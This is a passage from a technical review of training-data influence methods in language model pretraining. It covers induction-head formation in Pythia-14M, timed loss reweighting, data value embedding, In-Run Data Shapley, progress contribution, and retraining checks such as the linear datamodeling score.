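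However, Lee and colleagues set the chance level too low for rare classes. They assumed that predicting a token's class from random neighbours would be right at a rate equal to the class's share of all tokens. But the method divides the number of neighbours in each class by that share, which favours rare classes. If a class makes up 2% of tokens, 30 random neighbours include at least one of its members 45% of the time. One member gives a score of 50, which a class with a 30% share can match only with 15 of the 30 neighbours. Predictions from random neighbours would therefore be right for the rare class far more than 2% of the time. The improvement during training is better evidence than the comparison with chance, because the classes' shares stay the same. Lee and colleagues also used these predictions to choose the sampler settings for their main plots, although they found that the overall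 trends differed little between settings.

### Left and right delimiters

Very early in training, training on left delimiters helped the model predict right delimiters, and vice versa. This influence soon changed sign and became increasingly harmful as the model learned to tell them apart. The dog's effect on the sparrow in the small network reversed in a similar way, once the network had learned what the two have in common. Opening and closing brackets may likewise share properties that a model learns early, such as being common, but they rarely fit the same context. This explanation is only an analogy for language models, because no formula predicts the reversal there.

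Lee and colleagues also divided the delimiters into parentheses, square brackets, curly brackets and angle brackets, and measured the left and right marks of each type separately. For all types except parentheses, the two marks could become helpful to each other during training. If the four types were equally common, only a quarter of left-right pairs would match in type. The class average would then mostly reflect mismatched pairs such as "[" and ")", so it could be harmful even while "[" and "]" were helpful to each other.

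Delimiters and pieces of words also became linked by influence: left delimiters with word parts but not word ends, and right delimiters with word ends but not word parts. Lee and colleagues suggest that the linked classes play similar roles in structuring text. An opening bracket and the first piece of a word both leave something unfinished, which a closing bracket or a word end completes. The link between word parts and left delimiters spiked sharply late in training, so not all of these changes happen early, when the model learns basic word statistics.

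### How an induction head works

An induction head is an attention head that continues a repeated sequence by copying what followed it the first time. In the text "lamp river violin cactus lamp river", the repetition suggests that the next word is "violin". A model can find it in two steps:

1. A head in an earlier layer, called a previous-token head, adds information about each token to the position after it. The position of "violin" now contains the information that "river" came before it.
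2. At the second "river", the induction head attends to the position that has "river" before it. This is the position of "violin", and the head raises the probability of "violin" as the next word.

Induction heads don't depend on the meanings of words, so they also work on random tokens. Researchers therefore test for them with random token sequences, each followed by a copy of itself. A head's induction score is the share of its attention that goes to the token after the current token's earlier occurrence.

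### When the signal appears in Pythia-14M

In the public checkpoints of Pythia-14M, influence between induction-pattern tokens began to strengthen around step 128, kept strengthening for about 30,000 steps, and then fell. Lee and colleagues write that this timing matches an earlier study of Pythia's circuits, the groups of components that carry out a task together.

The start of the signal does not match that study well. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) found that induction heads in most models emerged soon after 2 billion tokens. At 2.1 million tokens per step, this is about step 950, whereas by step 128 a model has seen only 0.27 billion tokens. Their models had at least 70 million parameters, so a 14-million-parameter model might have differed. But Chen, Luo and Pan trained their own copy of Pythia-14M with frequent checkpoints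 and found that its main induction head formed between steps 1,000 and 2,000 (*Mechanistic Data Attribution*, 2026). The influence signal in the public model therefore probably began well before the heads formed.

One possible reason is that the induction-pattern class includes tokens that a model can predict without copying. Word pairs that recur within 55 tokens of ordinary text, such as "of the", are often common in text generally, and a model can learn from frequency alone that "the" often follows "of". The losses on such tokens could begin to vary together as soon as the model learns common pairs.

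The decline after 30,000 steps is also hard to interpret. Tigges and colleagues found that heads often stop performing a function late in training and other heads take it over, so performance on the task stays steady. In Pythia-160M, for example, one head began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at 30 billion. Weaker influence between induction tokens therefore does not necessarily mean the model has become worse at induction. Because the scores are correlations, they could also fall if the losses on these tokens began to vary more for unrelated reasons.

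### A retrained model and random sequences

The public checkpoints jump from step 512 to step 1,000, a gap too wide to show how an induction head forms, so Lee and colleagues trained a Pythia-14M model from scratch and saved it every 100 steps for the first 20,000 steps. They used the same text collection as the public run, but in a different order and on different hardware, so the two runs are not identical.

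They also measured influence on artificial sequences. The first half of each sequence is random, and the second half repeats it. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the best possible average loss on the random half is about 10.8, the natural logarithm of 50,000. On the repeated half, a model that copies perfectly has a loss of almost zero. Since no two sequences share a token, training on one can improve predictions on another only through a general ability to copy. The sampler still used ordinary text for its gradient steps.

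Influence between the repeated halves of different sequences rose suddenly, peaked and levelled off. Influence between the random halves, or between random and repeated halves, did not follow this pattern. The induction scores of the heads that became induction heads began to rise just before the influence between repeated halves did.

This evidence is much more specific than the class averages on ordinary text. Once a model has an induction head, a small change to that head's parameters raises or lowers the loss on all the repeated halves together, so the losses become correlated. Before the head exists, the sequences have little in common that could produce a correlation.

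The same mechanism limits what we can infer from the later plateau. When a head copies almost perfectly, more weight on repeated data can hardly lower the losses on the repeated halves. The small remaining variations in these losses can still be highly correlated, because they all come from the same head. Normalized influence can therefore stay high after induction data has stopped being useful.

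### Extra weight at different times

Lee and colleagues then tested whether the timing of induction data affects when the heads form. They trained a transformer with 3 million parameters for 15,000 steps on 13 million sequences from the Pile. In each altered run, they multiplied the loss on induction-pattern tokens by 4 during one window of 500 steps. A control run had no extra weight. All runs started from the same parameters and used the data in the same order. They mention five altered runs but list six windows.

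They tracked the highest induction score among the second-layer heads. They also measured influence between induction tokens over the first 6,000 steps of the control run. This influence became more helpful slowly until about step 2,000, then faster.

| Steps with extra weight | Effect on the induction heads |
|---|---|
| 0–500 and 1,000–1,500 | Delayed the heads or prevented them from forming |
| 2,000–2,500 | Changed little, though the score stayed high for longer after its peak |
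| 3,000–3,500 | No separate result reported |
| 4,000–4,500 and 5,000–5,500 | Sped up the heads, with scores rising rapidly during the window |

The control run also has two dates. The induction score peaks at step 9,000 in one passage, while the heads form at about step 7,000 in another. Both can be correct if the score kept rising after the heads formed. With extra weight in a favourable window, heads formed as early as step 5,000, about 2,000 steps earlier than in the control run if both dates refer to formation.

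Most surprisingly, extra weight in the early windows on the tokens that induction heads predict made the heads form later or not at all. Lee and colleagues take the less helpful influence scores at that stage as a sign that induction tokens interfered with one another. But average influence within a large set of tokens cannot be far below zero, so the tokens more probably had little effect on one another.

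Common word pairs could explain the delay without any such interference. Extra weight early in training on pairs like "of the" would push the model to predict them from frequency, which lowers the loss on many induction-pattern tokens without copying. A head that copies would then reduce the loss by less. Restricting the extra weight to rare repeated pairs would test this explanation, because a model can hardly predict those pairs without copying.

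Starting every run from the same parameters removes one source of variation, and Lee and colleagues attribute all the remaining differences to timing. The windows contain different texts because the order of the data is fixed, but the mix of texts probably differs little, since each window covers about 430,000 sequences if the run goes through the data once.

A more serious weakness is that the experiment has only one run per window. Any disturbance to training might change when a head forms, and without repeated runs the normal variation in timing is unknown. Putting the same extra weight on randomly chosen tokens would show how much of the delay or speed-up comes specifically from induction data. The experiment is still stronger evidence about timing than the influence curves alone, because it changes training and measures what happens afterwards.

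### Other experiments on induction data

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, also changed the loss weight of induction data in a 3-million-parameter transformer, but from the start of training, and they left the change in place. They selected tokens by how strongly each affected the balance between the induction circuit and the rest of the model, and multiplied the loss on those tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4, with four runs for each weight. A weight of 0 almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming. With weights of 2 and 4, the heads formed sooner and had higher scores. Models with a weight of 4 often had three induction heads, while unaltered models typically had one.

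In these runs, extra weight during the early steps did no lasting harm. It may have caused a delay that extra weight later in training more than offset. The sudden return to normal weight after 500 steps may also have disrupted learning in the shorter experiment. The choice of tokens also differs. The strongest examples Wang and Murfet show are rare biological terms from their second appearance onwards, so their selection may contain fewer pairs that a model can learn from frequency.

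Chen and colleagues asked which training sequences contribute most to a particular induction head. They scored all 1,024,000 sequences used to train Pythia-14M from steps 1,000 to 1,999, using a version of the classical influence formula that includes only the head's parameters. They measured each sequence's influence on how much the head raises the score of the correct next token in a repeated sequence, rather than on a query's loss. The highest-scoring sequences were very repetitive and included XML, LaTeX and meaningless strings.

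They then retrained the model to test these scores. Removing the gradients of the 100,000 highest-scoring sequences suppressed the head or delayed its formation, while inserting copies of those sequences at step 900 made it form sooner. The same changes with random sequences had little effect. In both the slowed and the accelerated runs, the heads eventually reached similar scores, so the data mainly affected how soon they formed. The model's ability to use earlier text for prediction improved or worsened along with the heads.

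Which stage the sequences came from made little difference. Chen and colleagues replaced the influential sequences in steps 1,400 to 1,500 with others from the beginning, middle or end of the thousand-step period, and all three replacements worked better than random ones. The head continued to develop even when they removed the gradients of 95% of the sequences in the window. They conclude that induction heads form through steady accumulation over many texts rather than through a few special examples, and that repetitive data speeds this up.

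This is consistent with the timed experiment, because Chen and colleagues changed where the sequences came from but always placed them at or near the time the head forms. They inserted the copies at step 900, shortly before the head appears in Pythia-14M, much as steps 4,000 to 5,500 come shortly before it appears in the other model's control run. Together, the two experiments suggest that the kind of text that helps an induction head stays much the same, but the benefit of adding more of it depends on how close the model is to forming one.

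### Whether influence can identify a good window in advance

Lee and colleagues expected extra weight to work best when induction tokens were strongly helpful to one another, but they also explain the results by how fast influence was becoming more helpful. These two rules can favour different times, because influence in the retrained Pythia-14M stayed high after it had stopped rising. In the timed experiment, the favourable windows came when influence was both stronger and rising faster than at the start, so the results fit either rule. They also fit a simpler rule that needs no influence scores, which is that extra weight works better the later it is applied, at least until the heads form.

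A further difficulty is that influence between repeated sequences in the retrained model began to rise just after the induction scores did, and an induction score takes far less computation. If both measures identify the same window of training, the influence calculation adds nothing for this ability.

A real forecast would have to use only checkpoints from before the window. Researchers could fix the rule and the sampler settings, train until the rule recommends extra weight, then continue the run as two copies, one with the extra weight and one without. They could start other copies at times the rule rejects. The rule should also reject times after the heads have formed, when influence is still high but extra weight can no longer speed up their formation.

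Repeating the test from several initializations would distinguish the influence rule from a fixed schedule. If heads form at step 5,000 in one run and step 9,000 in another, the influence rule should give a different window for each run, while a fixed schedule would give the same window for both. Wang and Murfet leave adjusting the data during training to future work. The most useful test would involve an ability for which researchers have no equivalent of the induction score, because they would then need influence to find the window.

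## Which batches and kinds of text matter early and late in pretraining

Induction heads are one of many abilities that a language model acquires in pretraining, its initial training on general text. Other researchers have studied the training text as a whole to find out when in a run it has the most influence and which kinds of text matter most. Their results seem to conflict, since one study finds that data from the middle of a run matters least and another finds that it matters most.

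### A high start, a low basin and a gradual rise

Wang and colleagues applied data value embedding, their version of the unrolling formula, to Pythia-410M as it trained on 1% of the Pile. They scored each training example by its influence on the final model's validation loss, then averaged the scores within each batch. Influence was very high for a short time at the start, while the loss was falling fast. It then dropped and stayed low for a long stretch, before climbing gradually back to a high level in the last part of the run.

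Large early gradients and the number of remaining steps also produce the same pattern in the 50-step run used earlier to illustrate unrolling. In the Pythia run, gradients are large and unstable for about the first 2,000 steps and then shrink rapidly, which leaves much of the early batches' effect intact. After step 2,000, gradient size changes slowly, so most of the difference between batches comes from how many steps follow them.

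Wang and colleagues also measured influence on intermediate checkpoints. Examples from the opening phase lost a lot of influence as training went on, but still ended with more than the examples that followed them. Examples from the basin lost influence slowly and ended with less than examples from late in the run.

This decline can mean that later training erased what the model learned from the early text, or that later texts taught the same material, as in the quantum-computing example. A low influence score is compatible with both explanations, but the final model's loss on the early text would help to distinguish them. The loss should still be low if later texts repeated the material, and should have risen again if later training erased it.

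A text's position in training can matter more than its content. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, for three epochs. Their query exactly matched a training text about a military video game. After the first epoch, a text about the history of war was the most influential, because the model had trained on the matching text during the low-influence basin. After the second and third epochs, the matching text ranked first.

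The three parts also appeared when GPT-2 trained from scratch on 1% of the Pile. But when a pretrained GPT-2 continued training on the Pile, there was no rise at the end. Small gradients could explain this. If the later gradients in the 50-step run were 0.1 instead of 1, each step would preserve 99.9% of earlier effects, and 95% of the first example's effect would remain at the end. Early and late data would then have about the same chance of affecting the final model. The pretrained GPT-2 did show a late rise on WikiText-103, which Wang and colleagues attribute to overfitting after three epochs on a small dataset.

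The calculation probably exaggerates the high scores at the start of the curve, partly because Wang and colleagues divided each batch's score by its learning rate to compare batches fairly. The learning rate rose to its maximum over the first 2,000 steps and then declined. If the rise was linear, the rate at step 200 was a tenth of the maximum, so leaving out that batch would have had a tenth of the effect of leaving out a batch with the same score at the maximum rate. The division also inflates the end of the curve, because the learning rate was low again by then.

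The second is the mismatch between plain gradient descent and AdamW, the optimizer in this run. AdamW divides the gradients by their recent size, and Wang and colleagues also scaled down any gradient larger than a fixed limit. The large early gradients therefore moved the parameters much less than the formula assumes. Deng and colleagues also found early scores to be the least accurate in their tests of unrolling. The high start may still be real. Wang and colleagues report some support for it from runs in which they selected data only in certain periods, but its height on the curve is uncertain.

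### Web pages and a mathematical query

An average over whole batches cannot show which kinds of text matter. In *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2025) scored each text in a run and added up the scores by source. Like TracIn's scores, theirs measure immediate effects, but the method divides each step's effect among the examples in the batch using the Shapley value, a game-theory rule for sharing a joint payoff.

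Suppose a batch contains two identical texts. Either one alone would lower the query's loss by 3, and both together would lower it by 4. Whichever text comes first adds 3 and the other adds 1, so each gets the average over the two orders, which is 2. Computing this average directly for a real batch would mean trying every subset of the examples, but for small steps the change in the query's loss that belongs to example z is approximately

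−η ∇ℓ(q; θₜ)ᵀ∇ℓ(z; θₜ) + (η²/2) ∇ℓ(z; θₜ)ᵀ H_q G

where H_q is the Hessian of the query's loss and G is the sum of the gradients in the batch. The first term is the same as TracIn's for a single step. The second adjusts for overlap with the rest of the batch, so near-copies share the credit.

Wang, Mittal and colleagues measured the influence of training data on a mathematical text over the first 10,000 steps of training GPT-2 on the Pile. Scientific papers from arXiv received far more credit than their share of the data. General web pages were helpful for the first few steps, then harmful, and finally had almost no effect. They suggest that web pages first teach grammar and common knowledge, which mathematical writing also needs, and become less relevant as the model learns more specialized material. In the small network, the dog's effect on the sparrow also went from helpful to harmful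 to almost zero.

The average score per text also shrank towards zero for every source. This third curve falls where the data value embedding curve rises. The immediate effect of a text is how much it helps the model at that moment, which decreases once the model has learned the easy material. Later steps do not reduce this effect, so coming late in training gives a text no advantage.

*Data Shapley in One Training Run* claims in its introduction that general text contributes relatively more at the start of training, whatever the downstream task. But the evidence for a change over time comes from one mathematical query, and web pages might stay helpful for much longer if the query were a recipe. The stretch of training was also very short. At 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens per step, 10,000 steps cover 164 million tokens, which a Pythia run processes in its first 78 steps.

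These scores again assume plain gradient descent, although the model was trained with AdamW. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters. Within a single run that used Adam, scores based on plain gradient descent correlated at 0.84 with the true effects of one step, compared with over 0.99 for a version designed for Adam. The correlation of 0.11 emphasized in the abstract is between scores from two separate runs with different optimizers. It shows that a text's value depends on the optimizer, not that the approximation fails within a run. At 0.84, broad comparisons between sources are reasonable, but rankings of individual texts are less reliable. The experiments used small models.

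### Progress towards the finished parameters

Nishida and colleagues avoided choosing a query at all, because they argue that no validation set represents everything a language model learns. For the whole update Δ at step t, their progress contribution is

2Δ·(θ_final − θₜ) − Δ·Δ

The first term raises the score for movement towards the endpoint, and the second lowers it for long steps, which can overshoot. Suppose a parameter is at 4 and will end at 10. A step of 2 contributes 24 − 4 = 20. A step of 12 contributes 144 − 144 = 0, because it takes the parameter to 16, which is as far from 10 as 4 is. To score one example, Nishida and colleagues replace one Δ in each term with the part of the update due to that example.

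Because public checkpoints are mostly 1,000 steps apart, they compute each example's gradient at the checkpoint before it. They also replace the remaining Δ with the whole movement between that checkpoint and the next. This seems to charge an example for a thousand steps of movement instead of one. But the terms rearrange to

2Δₖ·(θ_final − θ_mid)

where Δₖ is the example's part of the update and θ_mid is halfway between the two checkpoints. The approximation therefore measures each example's direction against the route from the middle of the interval to the endpoint, which is a sensible choice for an example that could have come at any point in the interval.

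Progress contribution has a built-in downward trend. If a parameter moves from 0 to its final value of 10 in ten equal steps, the contributions are 19, 17, 15 and so on down to 1, although every step covers the same distance. They add up to 100, the squared distance between the starting and final values. In a real run, the exact contributions of all the batches also add up to the squared starting distance. Some decline towards the end therefore comes from geometry. Low contributions at the start are more informative, because the distance is usually large then, so the early updates must have been small or poorly aimed.

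Nishida and colleagues scored 18 training runs, each with 154 checkpoints. Six were Pythia models ranging from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The other twelve came from PolyPythia, a set of runs that repeat Pythia's training with different initial parameters or data orders. From each interval between checkpoints, the researchers sampled 1,000 of the sequences used in training.

In Pythia-1.4B, the mean contribution rose substantially after the early stage, peaked around step 40,000 of 143,000 (28% of the way through training), and then declined until the end. Contributions also varied most between examples in this middle stage. Until about step 70,000, 0–1% of examples moved the model away from its final parameters. This share reached about 6% by step 90,000 and 8–10% near the end.

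The falling learning rate does not directly explain this increase, because within an interval it multiplies every example's score by a positive number, which cannot turn a positive score negative. The direction of the updates relative to the endpoint must have changed. One possible reason is that, near the end, the remaining path to the endpoint is short and depends partly on which texts happen to be in the last few batches, so the gradient of a typical text aligns with it less. About nine in ten examples still moved the model closer to the endpoint.

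### Hard texts, literature and STEM

To find out which texts affected the model most, Nishida and colleagues first divided the texts in each interval into five equal-sized groups by difficulty. They measured difficulty by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. They always computed perplexity with the finished 12-billion-parameter Pythia, so a text's difficulty did not change with the checkpoint.

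For Pythia-1.4B, the five difficulty groups contributed about equally early and late in training. In the middle, the hardest group's share rose from about 20% to 25%, while the easiest group's fell from about 20% to 15%. The advantage of hard texts disappeared towards the end, which does not fit the common idea that training should move steadily from easy to hard examples.

Part of the even split at the beginning and end could come from outliers, because Nishida and colleagues rescaled the contributions in each interval so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 1. Suppose two groups have average contributions of 2 and 3. If the lowest contribution in the interval is 0 and the highest is 10, the rescaled averages are 0.2 and 0.3, and the groups' shares are 40% and 60%. If one unusual text has a contribution of −40, the rescaled averages are 0.84 and 0.86 and the shares are almost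 equal, although neither group has changed.

Nishida and colleagues then compared texts by subject. A classifier assigned each text to one of 26 domains, and they sampled 100 texts from each domain in every interval. Common domains therefore had no advantage, and a domain with no special tendency would make up about 4% of any group. They examined the texts with the highest 5% and lowest 5% of contributions, 130 texts at each extreme.

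In the first half of Pythia-1.4B's training, STEM domains such as *Science* and *Computers and Electronics* made up a large part of the lowest-scoring group. Their share of that group later fell, and *Books and Literature* became more common in it. In the highest-scoring group, the share of STEM texts tended to grow. Early low-scoring texts included a passage of symbolic logic and some web-page markup, while part of an interview scored high. After step 100,000, a passage on computer simulations of materials scored high and a scene from a novel scored low.

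Nishida and colleagues relate this to two stages that an earlier study of PolyPythia described. Models acquire basic linguistic abilities between steps 1,000 and 10,000 and make most of their gains on downstream tasks between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Hard texts and STEM texts contributed relatively little in the first stage and more in the second. The effects of subject and difficulty may overlap, since technical texts can also be hard to predict. Nishida and colleagues leave separating them to future work.

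### How far the progress scores can be trusted

Nishida and colleagues retrained Pythia-70M over three of the intervals and saved the parameters at every step to compute contributions without the checkpoint approximation. The Pearson correlation between approximate and exact values was 0.62 for steps 1,000–2,000, 0.81 for steps 10,000–11,000 and 0.95 for steps 100,000–101,000. The approximation is worst early in training because the parameters change most between checkpoints then, so claims about the first few thousand steps are the weakest. The "exact" values still treat each example's update as plain gradient descent, so this comparison does not test the assumption about the optimizer.

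The scores also depend on which checkpoint is used as the endpoint. For Pythia-1.4B, Nishida and colleagues replaced the final checkpoint with earlier ones and scored the same examples from five intervals, which begin at steps 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 115,000 and 130,000. The table gives averages over the five intervals.

| Step used as the endpoint | Intervals that come after it | Rank correlation with the original scores | Overlap between the top 5% |
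|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 4 of 5 | −0.55 | 6% |
| 70,000 | 3 of 5 | −0.17 | 32% |
| 120,000 | 1 of 5 | 0.57 | 68% |
| 140,000 | 0 of 5 | 1.00 | 97% |

The correlations are probably negative because ordinary training after the reference checkpoint moves the model away from it, which tends to reverse the ranking. When the reference is step 30,000, four of the five intervals come after it. A fairer test would score only the intervals that come before both endpoints.

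The results vary more across model sizes than the paper's abstract suggests. The mean contribution was highest in the middle of pretraining for every Pythia size except 160 million parameters, where it was high early and late. In the group with the lowest contributions, the mix shifted from STEM texts towards literature in models with 410 million or more parameters, but STEM texts became more common towards the end in the two smallest models. In the group with the highest contributions, only the models with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters showed similar shifts.

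Nishida and colleagues suggest that small models go through the same stages more slowly, so training stops before they reach the later ones. Training the small models for longer would test this. Until then, the change from literature to STEM is best supported for the larger models, although 11 of the 18 runs used models of the two smallest sizes.

Domain patterns were consistent across repeated runs at the same size, so they are not accidents of a single run. They were very similar when only the initial parameters differed and slightly less so when only the data order differed. One run with 410 million parameters was an exception, but it had loss spikes and failed to learn properly. The differences between sizes remain, and the three standard PolyPythia runs with 160 million parameters repeated the increase in STEM texts among the lowest contributors seen in the small models.

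Nishida and colleagues also computed the gradient-alignment score for Pythia-1.4B, using held-out text from one of four domains as the query. Early in training, the highest-scoring texts came disproportionately from the same domain as the query, especially when the query was *Science*. When the query was literature or hobbies, STEM texts were common among the lowest scorers early on, which partly fits the progress results. But the scores did not consistently reproduce the later shift towards STEM, so that shift may be a feature of the model's movement through parameter space that does not appear when influence is measured on a particular kind of text.

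Distance in parameter space is also an imperfect measure of learning. For example, a network that multiplies its input by a and then by b makes the same predictions for every pair of values with ab = 6. If training ends at (2, 3), an update along this curve from (1, 6) towards (2, 3) counts as progress, even though the network's predictions do not change. Nishida and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and note that measures based on the model's predictions would require much more computation for pretraining runs.

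### Why one middle is low and the other high

Data value embedding and progress contribution measure different things about the same update. Suppose a parameter ends at 10. An update halfway through training moves it from 4 to 6, and later training preserves 7% of any change made at that point. The last update moves it from 9.8 to 10, and no later training alters that change.

| Update | Progress contribution | Change in the final value if left out |
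|---|---|---|
| Halfway, from 4 to 6 | 36 − 16 = 20 | 0.14 lower |
| Last, from 9.8 to 10 | 0.04 − 0 = 0.04 | 0.20 lower |

The update in the middle makes 500 times as much progress, yet leaving it out changes the final parameter less, because later data would supply most of the missing movement. A batch can therefore move the model a long way and still be almost entirely replaceable.

This difference is enough for one curve to be low in the middle and another to be high without the results contradicting each other. The studies also differ in other ways that affect the shape of the curves.

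| | Data value embedding | In-Run Data Shapley | Progress contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Estimated effect of leaving an example out on the final validation loss | Immediate effect on the loss of one mathematical text | Reduction in squared distance to the final parameters |
| Learning rate | Divided out | Included | Included |
| Model | Pythia-410M | GPT-2 | Pythia-1.4B |
| Amount of training shown | 1% of the Pile | 164 million tokens | 300 billion tokens |
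| Shape over time | High, low, then rising | Shrinks towards zero | Rises to a peak at step 40,000, then falls |

Dividing by the learning rate raises the data value embedding curve at both ends, where the rate was low. Progress contribution includes the learning rate, so its curve is lower at the ends by comparison. Plotting both measures with the learning rate included would show how much of the disagreement comes from this difference.

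The lengths of the runs are harder to reconcile. A full Pythia run goes through 1% of its training text in 1,430 steps. Measured in tokens, the entire run that Wang and colleagues studied would fit into the first two checkpoint intervals after step 512 in Pythia-1.4B's training. Because "early" and "late" are relative to such different amounts of training, the basin in one curve and the peak in the other occur at different stages of a model's development. Computing both scores on one run would remove this difference, but nobody has reported doing so for a language model.

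### Why the curves do not give a schedule

Nishida and colleagues write that their results lend empirical support to developers' common practice of adding more mathematics and code late in pretraining. The support is indirect, because a positive contribution shows only that a STEM text moved the model towards the parameters this run happened to reach. With more STEM text in the last third of training, the run would have reached different parameters, and the model might have been better or worse. Nishida and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not directly establish the effect of changing the mixture.

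Data value embedding comes closer to a causal claim because it estimates what would happen if one example were missing. But Wang and colleagues checked those estimates by retraining only small image networks, not Pythia. Each estimate also assumes that all the other examples stay in place. If one text on quantum computing has little effect because a hundred others follow it, low scores for all of them do not mean that training could do without the whole group. Moving a text is also different from removing it, because the text is added back at another step. To separate the effect of position from that of content, researchers would have to train on the same texts in different orders.

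Experiments that change the order of training data show that large blocks of early data can matter. *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026) trained models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters in two phases and varied only the data in the early phase. The final loss on English text was substantially higher when training began with other data than when it began with English. An average of single-example scores could easily miss this effect, because it comes from replacing a whole phase.

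Another experiment suggests that introducing STEM data late is not always best. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) varied both when code entered the training mixture, from 12 billion to 105 billion tokens into pretraining, and how much of the mixture it made up. Loss on code was lowest when code entered early and made up 80% of the mixture. Introducing code at 84 billion tokens as 30% of the mixture gave worse results than introducing it at 42 billion as 10%. The paper suggests that a model late in pretraining may no longer be flexible enough to adapt to a large share of specialized data.

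## Testing the effect of timing by training again

Retraining is the most direct check on an influence score. Researchers can remove some of the training data and compare the result with the predicted effect, or keep the data and change when the model trains on it. They have done both with small language models.

### The linear datamodeling score

The usual measure of agreement with retraining is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which *TRAK* (2023) introduced. It builds on *Datamodels* (2022), which predicted an image classifier's output by adding up one weight for each training example. Those sums correlated strongly with the average output of 100 models trained on the same examples. Computing the LDS takes four steps:

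1. Draw many random subsets of the training data.
2. For each subset, add up the influence scores of the examples it leaves out. This sum predicts how the query's loss will change.
3. Train a model on each subset and measure the actual change.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes, then average it over the queries.

A score of 1 means the predictions put the subsets in the right order, and 0 is chance.

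The commuter's four days form six pairs that she can leave out. The unrolling formula predicts that her loss changes by −1.25 without Monday, 0 without Tuesday, −2.5 without Wednesday and 5 without Thursday. The prediction for leaving out a pair is the sum of the changes for its two days.

| Days left out | Predicted change in loss | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Monday and Wednesday | −3.75 | 7.5 |
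| Tuesday and Wednesday | −2.5 | 0.63 |
| Monday and Tuesday | −1.25 | 0.63 |
| Wednesday and Thursday | 2.5 | 0 |
| Monday and Thursday | 3.75 | 5.63 |
| Tuesday and Thursday | 5 | 17.5 |

The rank correlation is 0.23. The formula correctly identifies the worst pair to lose, but its prediction for the two 40-minute journeys is badly wrong, because a sum of single effects cannot show that each journey makes up for the other's absence. The score also doesn't measure the size of the errors. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that any transformation that preserves the order leaves a rank correlation unchanged, so predictions ten times too large would score just as well.

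Randomness in training lowers the score too. Two models trained on the same subset differ if they start from different parameters or see the data in a different order. Bae and colleagues therefore used 100 subsets and trained on each one between 5 and 100 times, depending on the task, to get an average. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, calculated how much noise remains:

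measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + v/R)

Random differences between training runs limit the score that even perfect predictions can reach. Let v be the variance caused by these differences divided by the variance caused by the choice of subset. For an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, v was typically 3.43, so perfect predictions would score only 0.48 with one run per subset and 0.77 with five. For GPT-2 on WikiText-2, v was 0.39, and perfect predictions would score 0.85 with one run and 0.96 with five. A low score can therefore come from noisy retraining as well as from bad attribution.

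### MathaMAGICal's full run and short windows

Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (a different group from Lee, Smith and colleagues) avoided this noise in *MathaMAGICal*. Their altered runs resume from the same saved parameters and optimizer state as the original and use the remaining data in the same order. The results differ only because of the missing data, so a good method can score close to 1. But this score describes a single run, whereas the standard LDS describes the average over many possible runs, so the two are not directly comparable.

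The researchers trained models with 86 million and 152 million parameters from scratch, on half web text and half synthetic arithmetic. The 200 test problems require adding and then multiplying, such as taking 7, adding 45 and multiplying by 3. The training data include both operations and other sequences, such as multiplying and then adding, but never adding and then multiplying. Models trained without arithmetic solve none of the test problems. The researchers used MAGIC, which differentiates through the optimizer's steps, to score each 512-token block by its influence on the loss on the test solutions.

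Numerical overflow left 44.7% of the blocks without a usable score over the 86-million-parameter model's full run of 30,518 steps. The researchers then clipped the backward signal whenever it grew too large, which did not change the training itself. This made all the scores finite, but their LDS was only 0.217 with one random seed and 0.168 with another.

Those two results come from only 12 subsets each. A rough 95% interval around 0.217 runs from −0.4 to 0.7, so the experiment gives no evidence that the clipped scores work but does not rule out a moderate correlation. There is still good reason to distrust the scores, because clipping at one step also shrinks the signal that reaches all earlier steps, which distorts the comparison between early and late blocks.

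Short windows worked far better. In each of four windows, the 152-million-parameter model trained for 100 steps from a saved checkpoint on blocks it had not seen. The researchers then repeated the 100 steps with a random 1% of the blocks removed, for 48 different subsets and eight queries.

| Window | Starting step | Problems solved at the start | Loss on the test solutions | Typical change from removal, relative to that loss | Median LDS |
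|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the skill | 1,510 | 0 of 200 | 0.342 | 0.08% | 0.991 |
| Skill appearing | 2,114 | 17 of 200 | 0.101 | 0.22% | 0.863 |
| Skill forming | 2,718 | 89 of 200 | 0.0067 | 1.1% | 0.992 |
| Skill present | 4,530 | 174 of 200 | 0.00055 | 1.1% | 0.991 |

The absolute effect of removing data fell by a factor of 44 from the first window to the last, but the effect relative to the remaining loss rose by a factor of about 14. So whether data matters more early or late in this run depends on the scale used.

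The predictions were least accurate when the skill first appeared, but the smaller model did not show this pattern. Its scores rose steadily, from 0.61 before the skill appeared to 0.93 once it was present, so it doesn't support the idea that this stage is especially hard to predict.

The researchers also scored blocks with a baseline, the simplest form of checkpoint influence, which takes the product of two gradients at the window's starting checkpoint. Its LDS was 0.21 and 0.13 on two of the larger model's windows, and between −0.08 and 0.10 on four of the smaller model's windows. On the same subsets, MAGIC's LDS was between 0.57 and 0.99 across all six windows. The baseline's most helpful blocks were mostly arithmetic and its most harmful were mostly web text. This looks plausible for an arithmetic test despite the baseline's low LDS, so plausible examples are weak evidence that an influence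 method works.

This result does not cover every checkpoint method. The team tried SOURCE, but it exceeded a 24-hour limit before processing its first segment, and they did not test Bayesian influence.

### Why short windows are easier

MAGIC predicts linearly from an exact derivative, so it is accurate only while the altered run stays close to the original. Removing 1% of the blocks for 100 steps barely separates the two runs. Over a longer stretch, the gap can grow until the linear prediction is no longer accurate. At the full run's growth rate of 0.4 to 0.5% per step, an effect grows by about half in 100 steps and becomes five to seven times as large in 400. Clipping keeps the numbers finite but doesn't keep the two runs close together.

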